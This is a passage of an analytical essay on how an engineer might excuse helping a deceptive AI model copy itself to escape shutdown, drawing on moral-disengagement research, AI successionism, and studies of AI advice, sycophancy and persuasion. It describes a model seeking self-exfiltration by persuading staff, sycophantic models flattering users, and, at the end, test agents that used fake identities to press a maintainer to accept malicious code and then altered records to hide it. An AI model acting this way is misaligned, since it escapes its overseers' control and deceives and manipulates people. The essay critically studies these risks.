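Anybody can make up a tiny probability of an enormous result. The engineer could just as easily imagine a one in a million chance that the copied model prevents a plague and saves everyone. If she has no evidence for either story, perhaps they cancel out. If she always followed the arithmetic, she would also be easy to manipulate. The model could tell her that billions will die unless she helps, and she would have to obey if she gave this even a one in a million chance of being true. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

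Uncertainty about a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. Suppose the engineer thinks the added risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a thousand. The average is about one in 2,000, for an expected toll of about four million. The higher risk accounts for nearly all of that toll, so her uncertainty gives her more reason for caution than the lower risk alone would.

The two stories about the copied model also don't cancel out, because the model has a record of deception and its developers can no longer correct it once it is on a server they don't control. Other approaches to risk support the same conclusion. Coleman and colleagues mention theories that allow for greater risk aversion, and a version of the precautionary principle that puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of lesser goals.

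The most important factor seems to be how much would be lost by being careful. If avoiding a small, speculative risk meant closing hospitals, it could be sensible to ignore the risk until there was better evidence. The engineer only has to decline a favour, and if her company stores the model, a later decision can undo the shutdown. She doesn't need an exact probability of harm to see that wrongly refusing would be easier to correct than wrongly helping the model escape.

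### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

The engineer may believe that this model could never cause a catastrophe. If she is sincere, she disagrees with her colleagues about the facts and is not morally disengaging. Informed people disagree widely about such risks. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from all causes was 6%, but no survey can measure the risk from one copied model.

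But her situation makes that belief very comfortable. The model thanks her, remembers what she told it about her week and asks whether she is all right, while nobody who might be harmed is there to object. She can see the good she is doing straight away, and she may never learn about any harm. (She would have a further excuse if she thought the victims mattered less, which is a separate mechanism.)

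One experiment by Coleman and colleagues shows how an estimate can move in a convenient direction. They spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some participants to multiply an event's probability by its impact, and told them to use this method when answering. These participants gave extinction no more priority than the control group did, but their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. The lesson may have made them think more carefully about probability, or they may have lowered the estimate so that the arithmetic would support what they already wanted to prioritise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

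A belief about risk is easier to check for bias than a moral opinion because the engineer can put a number on it. She could estimate the chance that an identical model would do serious damage if it escaped from a rival company. If she says one in a hundred for the rival's model and one in a million for her own company's model, which thanks her, she needs to explain the difference. She could also predict how the model will behave in its next few safety tests and see whether she is too optimistic.

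If her doubt is sincere, she should be about as critical of reassuring evidence as of alarming evidence. Rejecting the safety team's report because the sample was small and then accepting the model's promise that it was harmless would be a bad sign. A gap between what she tells colleagues and what she does privately would be worse, as it was for the tobacco companies. If she says there is no danger but keeps the copy off her own computer because she doesn't trust it, she doesn't believe it is safe.

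## Dehumanization, blame and the claim that humanity is obsolete

The engineer may accept that the model could kill people and still feel little guilt if she thinks those people don't matter much or brought it on themselves. Bandura calls these two excuses dehumanization and attribution of blame. People usually direct them at a particular group, such as an enemy or a despised minority, but some admirers of AI say similar things about the whole human species.

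### The 1975 shock experiment

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked young men to supervise groups of students who were supposedly making decisions in another room. When a group decided badly, the supervisor punished it with an electric shock from level 1 to 10, though nobody really received the shocks. Beforehand, the supervisors overheard an assistant talking about the group. Some heard that its members were perceptive and understanding, some heard that they were rotten and like animals, and others heard nothing about their character. The researchers also varied responsibility by having some supervisors choose the shock level alone and others share the decision.

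Supervisors gave the strongest shocks to groups they had heard insulted and the weakest to groups they had heard praised. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, but how a group had been described made more difference. They gave the praised groups weak shocks whether or not they shared responsibility, and whether or not the shocks seemed to improve the group's decisions. They gave the insulted groups stronger shocks as the experiment went on, especially when the shocks did no good.

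The insult's effect on the supervisors is harder to determine. "Rotten" is a judgement of character, so they may have thought they were punishing bad people rather than less-than-human ones. Later research makes this a serious possibility, including a 2024 study whose title states its main finding, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. The supervisors may also have taken the assistant's remark as a hint that the researchers wouldn't mind harsh punishment.

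Webber (2014) thought that earlier research left cause and effect unclear, and ran four experiments on killing insects. Participants were more willing to kill insects that seemed less human, killed more of them and felt less guilty. But three of the four experiments made some insects seem more like people, so the results, like the mild treatment of the praised groups in the 1975 experiment, may mainly show that human qualities protect a victim.

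If so, the engineer might not need to think less of people. She could find it painful to let the company shut down a model that seems like a person to her, yet feel little about the strangers the model might harm.

### Seeing people as animals or as machines

*Dehumanization* (2006), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, describes two forms of dehumanization. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as reason and self-control. Calling refugees vermin is an example. In the mechanistic form, people deny others the qualities that make up human nature, such as warmth and emotion, and so treat them as objects or machines. A manager who thinks of staff only as units of output does this.

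The distinction came from research in which people rated personality traits. According to In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, the researchers asked whether each trait was unique to humans and whether it was part of human nature, and were surprised to find that the two were quite different. Curiosity, for example, seems very human, but cats have it too.

Both forms could matter at an AI company, and neither requires hatred. An engineer who ranks minds by intelligence may start to think of ordinary people as slow-witted animals, and one who sees the public only as usage figures may forget that people have feelings.

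### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Dehumanization doesn't seem to encourage all violence equally. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, which distinguishes harm that people do to get something else from harm that they think the victim deserves. A robber who shoots someone for money doesn't particularly want the victim to suffer, and finds it easier to pull the trigger if the victim seems to have no inner life. Someone taking revenge wants the victim to suffer and to understand why, which requires a victim who can think and feel, as the researchers explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*.

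In their experiments, dehumanization increased the first kind of violence but not the second. Fincher and colleagues objected that the experiments measured only whether people deny that a victim has thoughts and feelings, which is a narrow definition of dehumanization. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended the narrow definition as a strength. They added that their critics accepted the main point, that people who see less of a mind in others are less troubled by harming them for gain.

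The engineer's case is closer to the robber's, because she wants the model to survive and any harm to strangers would be a side effect. So dehumanization could help her in the way Bandura expected, unless she has come to think that people deserve what the model might do to them.

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts the whole idea of dehumanization. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, Over (2021) accepts that propagandists compare people with rats and lice, but argues that even in the most extreme cases nobody treats the victims like nonhuman creatures. Propagandists may deny them some human qualities while crediting them with others, for example by calling them traitors, an accusation that only makes sense against humans. She also questions whether seeing people as less than human leads to the harm.

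Other psychologists defended the research on dehumanization. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called the view Over criticized an "unrecognizable straw man". Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought she had raised useful questions but had mostly attacked an exaggerated version of the theory.

The historical evidence is mixed. *Dehumanization and mass violence* examined how Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described the minds of Jews. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda portrayed them as less and less capable of feeling, as Bandura's theory would predict. Once the Holocaust had begun, it portrayed them as more capable of planning and acting, as a feared conspirator would have to be. This fits Over's point that propagandists grant their victims some human qualities.

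The evidence still seems to support the modest claim that people find it somewhat easier to harm others for gain when they aren't thinking about what those others feel. It gives much less support to the idea that people who commit atrocities literally see their victims as animals, or that rude language about a group is enough to show that the speaker would harm it.

### Blaming the victims

Attribution of blame means that people hold victims or circumstances responsible for harm they themselves cause. Bandura pointed out that conflicts usually involve a series of provocations by both sides, so each side can pick one of the other's acts and treat it as the beginning. People who do this see themselves as innocent and their violence as self-defence. They can also blame circumstances and say they had no choice.

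Blaming the victim differs from displacing responsibility, which means claiming that somebody else made the decision. An engineer who copied an AI model might fully accept that copying it was her own idea and still blame the company for building a deceptive system and then trying to delete it. She could say that if the model causes a disaster, the company deserves it for creating the model.

Some of this could be fair, since a company that carelessly trains a dangerous model deserves blame. But the excuse works only if she forgets who would suffer. The people at risk include millions who never worked for the company, used its products or had any say in what it built. She would need a complaint against humanity in general to blame them as well.

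### What successionists have written and said

Successionism, the wish or willingness to see AI replace humanity, existed before it had that name. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of the same name. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay by Kulveit (2025), quotes Moravec as saying that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

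Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is perhaps the most famous successionist, though his reputation rests on other people's accounts. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to letting digital minds take over. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) attributes to Page the claim that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. That wording is the physicist Max Tegmark's, from a summary of Page's side of an argument in *Life 3.0* (2017).

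The argument against speciesism would protect people as well as any AI systems that have interests. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" well known, used it to argue that equal interests should count equally whatever species they belong to. If an AI could suffer as much as a person, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its pain. Equally, a human's interest in staying alive doesn't count for less because a smarter being has arrived.

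Richard Sutton, who shared computer science's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made the most explicit case that succession is coming. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can make everyone agree to stop.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
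4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the cleverest people don't run most countries, and human institutions might be able to limit what AI systems control. The argument also leaves open whether the result would be good. Sutton seemed to recognise this when he said it was up to us whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

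Sutton prefers to see AI systems as offspring. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, in which Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked about AI systems wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children leaves out that most parents expect their children to outlive them, not to kill them, and that societies lock up adults who are a danger to others.

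Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that life and intelligence are examples. He concludes that people should help this process along by developing AI as fast as possible. Vox quotes him as writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that anyone should help, just as the fact that a forest fire turns stored energy into entropy is no reason to spread one.

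Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs events about what he calls a "worthy successor". According to Torres, Faggella means an AI so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly choose to have it govern instead of humanity. At his symposium in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame carried by humanity, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. This assumes that AI would be conscious. If it weren't, replacing humanity with AI would end consciousness instead of extending it.

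The philosopher Derek Shiller has given a more academic version, which Torres also quotes. Resources are limited, and those that keep humans alive might one day support artificial creatures with better lives. If that happens, Shiller argues, it would be kinder to have artificial children than natural ones, and we should "engineer our extinction". He doesn't propose killing anyone, since people could stop having children. But his conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a better life for someone else is enough reason for a whole species to end. Most people wouldn't accept this reasoning about their own families, since a couple don't do wrong by having a child just because their neighbours could have had a happier one.

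Kulveit makes an objection that applies to most of these writers. It is fairly easy to defend the claim that some kind of succession could be good at some time, but much harder to defend the claim that the kind that will happen if nobody prevents it would be good. A reader who accepts the first claim can easily slide into accepting the second.

### Predicting replacement, welcoming it and working for it

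A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. Altman used the same word in 2017, as a warning. In 2025 Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is such a bootloader. His forecast had hardly changed in eleven years, but he no longer expressed hope or regret.

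That omission doesn't show that he now welcomes the outcome. People often confuse several positions that would have very different consequences for the engineer.

| Position | Example | What it would mean for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement is likely | Musk's messages | No reason to help, just as a doctor who expects a patient to die has no reason to hurry it |
| Replacement would be acceptable under certain conditions | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he would give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other | A reason to help only if the conditions hold |
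| Replacement by the right kind of AI would be good | Faggella's worthy successor | A reason to find out whether this AI is the right kind |
| People should speed up AI whatever happens to humanity | Verdon's e/acc | A reason to build AI faster, usually openly and legally |
| People should secretly help an AI that has deceived its developers | None of the people above seems to have called for this | A direct reason to copy the model |

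Torres puts several of these people in one camp and calls them pro-extinctionists, but the camp includes Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence. The most useful part of Torres's criticism is the distinction between terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who says they want to prevent "human extinction" may mean only the final kind, and be content for our species to die out if it leaves successors. Torres also discusses the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when a New York Times interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, and then said yes.

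Talk of inevitability makes it easier to drift from the top of the table towards the bottom. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it. That doesn't follow even if the revolution is certain, because people may still be able to influence when and how it happens. An event's timing can matter even when the event is certain, as it does with death.

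The table also shows that successionism would give the engineer little support, even if she believed in it. Faggella requires a successor to be worthy, and the engineer has no evidence that her model is conscious or cares about anyone. A thoughtful successionist should object to handing the future to a deceptive model just because it was the first to seek control.

### Whether people can dehumanize their own species

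Some of this language closely fits Haslam's two forms of dehumanization. In a post that Kulveit quotes, Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a stupid ending for life on Earth, which likens people to animals. The bootloader metaphor likens them to a component and implies that humanity exists to serve something else, though nobody designed humanity for that purpose.

There is good reason to doubt that this is dehumanization in Bandura's sense, because successionists are talking about themselves, their friends and their children too. A soldier who calls the enemy rats makes an exception for himself, but someone who accepts their own death along with everybody else's does not. Many successionists also don't deny that humans think and feel. Faggella has written of a being as far above man "as man is above rodents", which ranks the AI higher without necessarily degrading humans.

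The comparison still has some of the effect of dehumanization, because people poison rats and experiment on them, and it encourages the reader to accept a higher being doing the same to us. It also assumes that a being of greater value has the right to displace lesser ones. We don't reason this way about people. A surgeon may save more lives than a shop assistant, but that doesn't give her the right to take his house.

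The speakers' sacrifice may also be smaller than it sounds. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel talked over drinks with some attendees of the New York symposium. A biologist there hoped that humans would merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. Dividing people in this way is much closer to ordinary dehumanization. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if nobody survived, because the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human writing. He may be sincere, but he gives up nothing by being cheerful about an event that he may think is decades away.

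To help separate the two cases, we could ask whether the speaker would accept the same outcome if the AI spared everyone except them and their family. Someone who is at peace with the end of humanity but horrified by this hasn't really included themselves in what they were giving up. Similarly, we could ask the engineer whether she would still copy the model if she knew it would harm her sister first.

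### The claim that humanity deserves it

Some people reach a similar conclusion out of guilt. They reason that humans have driven other species to extinction, damaged the climate and raised billions of animals in misery for food, so it might only be fair for something better to replace them. An essay in Aeon describes how people came to see history as a record of greed and violence, until the future "seemed to belong to someone – or something – else". *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* distinguishes this anti-humanism from transhumanism, which admires the science and technology that anti-humanists deplore. A successionist can combine the two by condemning humanity's past while celebrating the machines it builds.

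The charge against humanity is partly true, and what people do to farm animals is particularly hard to defend. (The argument that AI would govern better is separate, because it concerns the future and not what people deserve.) But punishment is supposed to fall on the guilty, and replacing humanity would also punish newborn babies, victims of other people's cruelty, and people who have spent their lives protecting animals. It wouldn't help the animals either unless the AI happened to care about them, and there is no reason to expect that of a misaligned AI.

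The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that we are only apes. If humans can't reason or control themselves any better than other animals, they can't be guilty of much. We don't think chimpanzees deserve extinction for sometimes killing each other. Anyone who condemns humanity has to assume that people have a conscience and could have acted differently, which animalistic dehumanization denies.

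Moral outrage and dehumanization tend to go together, at least modestly. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* reports that in three studies of attitudes to criminals, participants who felt more disgust, anger or contempt also dehumanized the offenders more, with correlations between .21 and .37. Rai and colleagues found, though, that dehumanization doesn't increase the violence people think is deserved. An engineer who was furious about factory farming might both blame humanity and think less of it. Her anger would probably matter more, and she might then want people to suffer, which would make her more dangerous than someone who merely didn't think about them.

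### Successionism as relief from distress

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, focuses more on why successionism spreads than on whether it is true. He begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to see themselves as good. Others are sad that they may become useless, afraid of dying, anxious to be on the winning side, or used to thinking that technology makes life better. An idea that removes these tensions has an advantage over competing ideas, whether or not it is true.

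Successionism removes most of them at once by casting the builder as a hero, the loss of human control as progress, and the future as good. Kulveit acknowledges that people more often use other justifications, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work closest to the technology. His account closely resembles moral disengagement, because in both a belief protects a person's good opinion of themselves. However, Kulveit is mainly describing how ideas compete, and Bandura how a person acts.

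Readers who commented on the essay raised serious objections. One complained that it explained its opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that anyone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Such an essay might claim that people enjoy believing in catastrophe because it makes them feel they know an important secret. Another reader doubted that successionists feel much distress, arguing that they are so used to thinking of progress as good that they never seriously consider the downside. A reader who shared some of the views the essay criticized said he had no such guilt to relieve, because he didn't work in AI.

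Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or control anything, and because hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he describes. This is a reasonable start, but philosophers' opinions are evidence about whether a view is true, a question he had set aside. Showing that a belief is comfortable also doesn't show that it is false.

His account is a plausible guess about some people, but nobody seems to have tested it. If he is right, people should become more sympathetic to successionism after they join an AI company, and those whose sympathy grows should worry less. His explanation would look much weaker if people who already hold these views seek out such jobs, or if people adopt the views without ever having been worried.

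### How many people hold these views

No survey seems to have measured how many people think AI should replace humanity. The nearest results concern control, such as the Global Dialogues question on whether AI should decide the rules everyone lives under. About a third of respondents didn't answer "never", but they can't all be counted as successionists, since someone might be willing to let AI write the tax code without wanting it to replace humanity.

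Journalists and critics have had to rely on impressions. Torres writes that the idea of replacing humanity with AI has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, and cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI researchers who think it would be good to wipe people out. Vox says the view isn't fringe, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the New York symposium. But they came by invitation to an event on that subject, and some may have been curious or opposed. Faggella himself told a guest, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably "the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with that view.

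A useful survey would ask separately whether respondents expect AI to replace humanity, whether they would welcome that, and what they would be willing to do about it. It should also specify what would happen to people now alive, because someone who imagines a gradual change over a thousand years may answer very differently from someone who imagines a massacre. It would also need to reach people who work on the most advanced models. In an interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that their personal beliefs are unusually important because so few people have the skills to build such systems. If only three people at the engineer's company can copy the model, for example, their beliefs matter far more than the national average.

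## AI systems as a source of moral advice and excuses

If only a few people can copy a model, the model could try to change what those people believe. An engineer with this access could ask the model whether helping it would be wrong, and use its answer as an excuse instead of inventing one or getting one from a colleague.

The model could fit its answer to her. A slogan about progress has to appeal to thousands of readers, but the model may be able to draw on earlier conversations that showed she distrusts her manager or worries about animal suffering. It could also easily keep offering excuses. In the 1996 study of Italian pupils, those who accepted one excuse were only slightly more likely than the others to accept any other, so trying several would improve the model's chances of persuading her. If each of eight excuses had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least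 one would work is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), though she would probably become suspicious well before the eighth.

Someone who asked a misaligned AI whether to help with its project would be taking advice from the party that benefits if she accepts it. Con artists also give self-serving advice, but each of them can only work on a few people at a time, whereas an AI system could advise many.

Experiments on AI advice have measured its effects on judgement, intention and behaviour, which are easy to confuse. The engineer might decide that helping is acceptable, say that she will help, or actually copy the model at the risk of losing her job. Most of the experiments measure only judgements, and people often approve of things they would never do themselves.

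### Advice that changes judgements

Early research used the runaway train dilemma. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that ChatGPT sometimes advised sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they read, and they underestimated its influence on them. The advice also seems to depend on the version of ChatGPT. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that a later version was more inclined to judge such dilemmas by total consequences.

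AI advice doesn't influence every decision. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. But decisions based on negative emotions were particularly hard to shift, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems. One was whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when you could get $300 for it online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish,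 on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot some questions of their own, and then answered the dilemma again after reading the chatbot's advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless answers. It told one participant, who had asked about lazy teammates, to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this chatbot −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful one. Yet the same advice about the dilemma was equally persuasive from either chatbot.

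Answers changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice. Some of this change is probably noise, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people consider each answer separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

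This suggests that the model's record may protect the engineer less than she might expect. But the chatbot in the experiment had been useless, not dishonest, and had nothing to gain from the sale of a laptop. Participants also had no reason to be wary. They judged what someone should do in an imaginary case, so the study didn't measure their own intentions or actions.

### Models that tell people they are right

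Sycophancy, in AI research, is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It is closer to moral disengagement than ordinary advice is, because it directly affects how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had condemned all of these posters, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

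The human approval rate in these figures was zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts that people had condemned. For general requests for advice, they counted only replies that clearly took a side, 885 of 3,027 for a typical model. They tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a dispute from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply approved.

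| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on amends was much smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about it. The engineer's decision would be real too, so the last row is probably the best guide.

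According to the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so the difference could have arisen because approval made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both. The researchers left one out partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

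The researchers present willingness to make amends as an intention, but the questions were partly about what participants thought they should do. Participants rated statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", which someone can agree with without ever apologising. Participants' messages to the other person are somewhat closer to behaviour. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. This analysis was exploratory, and writing an apology for a researcher to read is much easier than making one in person.

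The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This resembles Bandura's claim that people find harm easier to accept when they don't see the victim. If the engineer asked the model whether she was being disloyal to her company, it could reassure her without mentioning the strangers she might put at risk.

But the experiments don't establish that participants were morally disengaging. Some may have sincerely concluded from the model's arguments that they had done nothing wrong. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether participants would still condemn a stranger who had done the same thing.

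People rated the model that told them they were right as more trustworthy and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". An engineer who felt uneasy might therefore go back to the model that had reassured her and avoid the colleague who hadn't.

### Advice that changes what people do

In 2024, Leib, Köbis and colleagues published one of the first experiments on how AI advice affects actual behaviour. Participants read advice and then reported the result of a private die roll, with higher numbers earning more money. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people lie more, whether a person or an AI had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. Honesty cost participants money, but as in the later experiments on delegation, the amount was small and the lie had no obvious victim.

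*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, which measured an action as well as opinions. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, before and after discussing the issue by text with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

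| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| AI models | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In two four-hour coaching sessions, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

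The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, even if some were wrong. Participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader had made things up.

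So tailoring an excuse to the engineer may matter less than one might expect. Human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The model might persuade her better by giving her thirty reasons why the copy is safe than by mentioning her difficult manager. But if she believed those reasons, she would be mistaken about the danger rather than morally disengaged.

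In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and others to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is the clearest evidence here that an AI can talk people into an act that costs them something. But participants could lose at most £1, which they had just been given, and giving to a children's charity breaks nobody's moral standards. The engineer would be risking her career to do something she believes is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, so we can't assume that someone who changes her mind will act on it.

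Most of the influence also faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, the researchers asked participants the policy questions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

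If the model's influence on the engineer faded, she would be unlikely to keep helping it for years unless it kept talking to her. But she could still do it a single favour, such as copying it on the evening of their conversation, before she changed her mind the following week.

### When a model encourages restraint

The same experiments suggest that AI can make people behave better. Altruistic advice made people's answers less selfish in the laptop dilemma, and an AI raised more money for charity than professionals did. The disapproving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have made people more willing to apologise. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that participants adjusted their judgements towards an AI's advice, especially when the advice was based on moral rules rather than total consequences.

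Encouraging restraint may still be harder than excusing the lack of it. Advice to be honest had no effect in the die-roll experiment, and selfish advice changed people's answers more than altruistic advice in the laptop study. One possible reason is that people already know they should be honest and kind, so they learn nothing new from such advice, but they can use a respectable reason to be selfish. Another is that people who already favoured the altruistic answer had less room to move towards it.

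The donation experiment shows that this isn't a general rule. In that experiment, the AI told people specifically what their money would do, which they may not have known. An engineer who consulted a different AI model might get more from an account of who could be hurt, and how, than from a reminder that secrecy is wrong. But she would have to describe the situation honestly, because if she asked whether it was all right to "make a backup", she would probably get the answer she wanted.

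### Knowing that the adviser is an AI

Labels seem to make little difference. Landes and colleagues found that participants trusted the philosopher more than ChatGPT, at least when the advice was altruistic, but his name didn't make the advice more persuasive. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, yet it affected their judgement and their willingness to make amends just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Telling participants the source made no difference to dishonesty in the 2024 die-roll experiment either. (Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, so their study can't settle the matter.)

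Reminding the engineer that she is talking to a machine would therefore probably not help, because she already knows that. It matters more that this machine has a stake in her decision. None of these experiments tested an adviser with such a stake, since the adviser gained nothing when people took its advice.

Research on human advisers suggests that knowing about an adviser's stake may not be enough to protect people from biased advice. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. But Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so an engineer who kept in mind that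 the model had a stake in its advice might be harder to sway.

A model's stake in the outcome could even make its advice more persuasive to an engineer who sympathizes with it as a possible victim. People don't discount a prisoner's plea for mercy just because his own life is at risk, though they usually do discount a salesman's claims about the car he is selling.

Researchers could test this by giving participants the same argument against shutting down an AI and varying whether it came from that AI, an unrelated AI or a person. Participants could then give up some of their pay to prevent the shutdown. Before offering that choice, the researchers should ask participants whether they approve of helping the AI and whether they would help it themselves, to see how many who say yes to either question go on to pay.

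### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

AI systems have already tried to get people's cooperation outside such experiments. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

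In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project that anyone can contribute to. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

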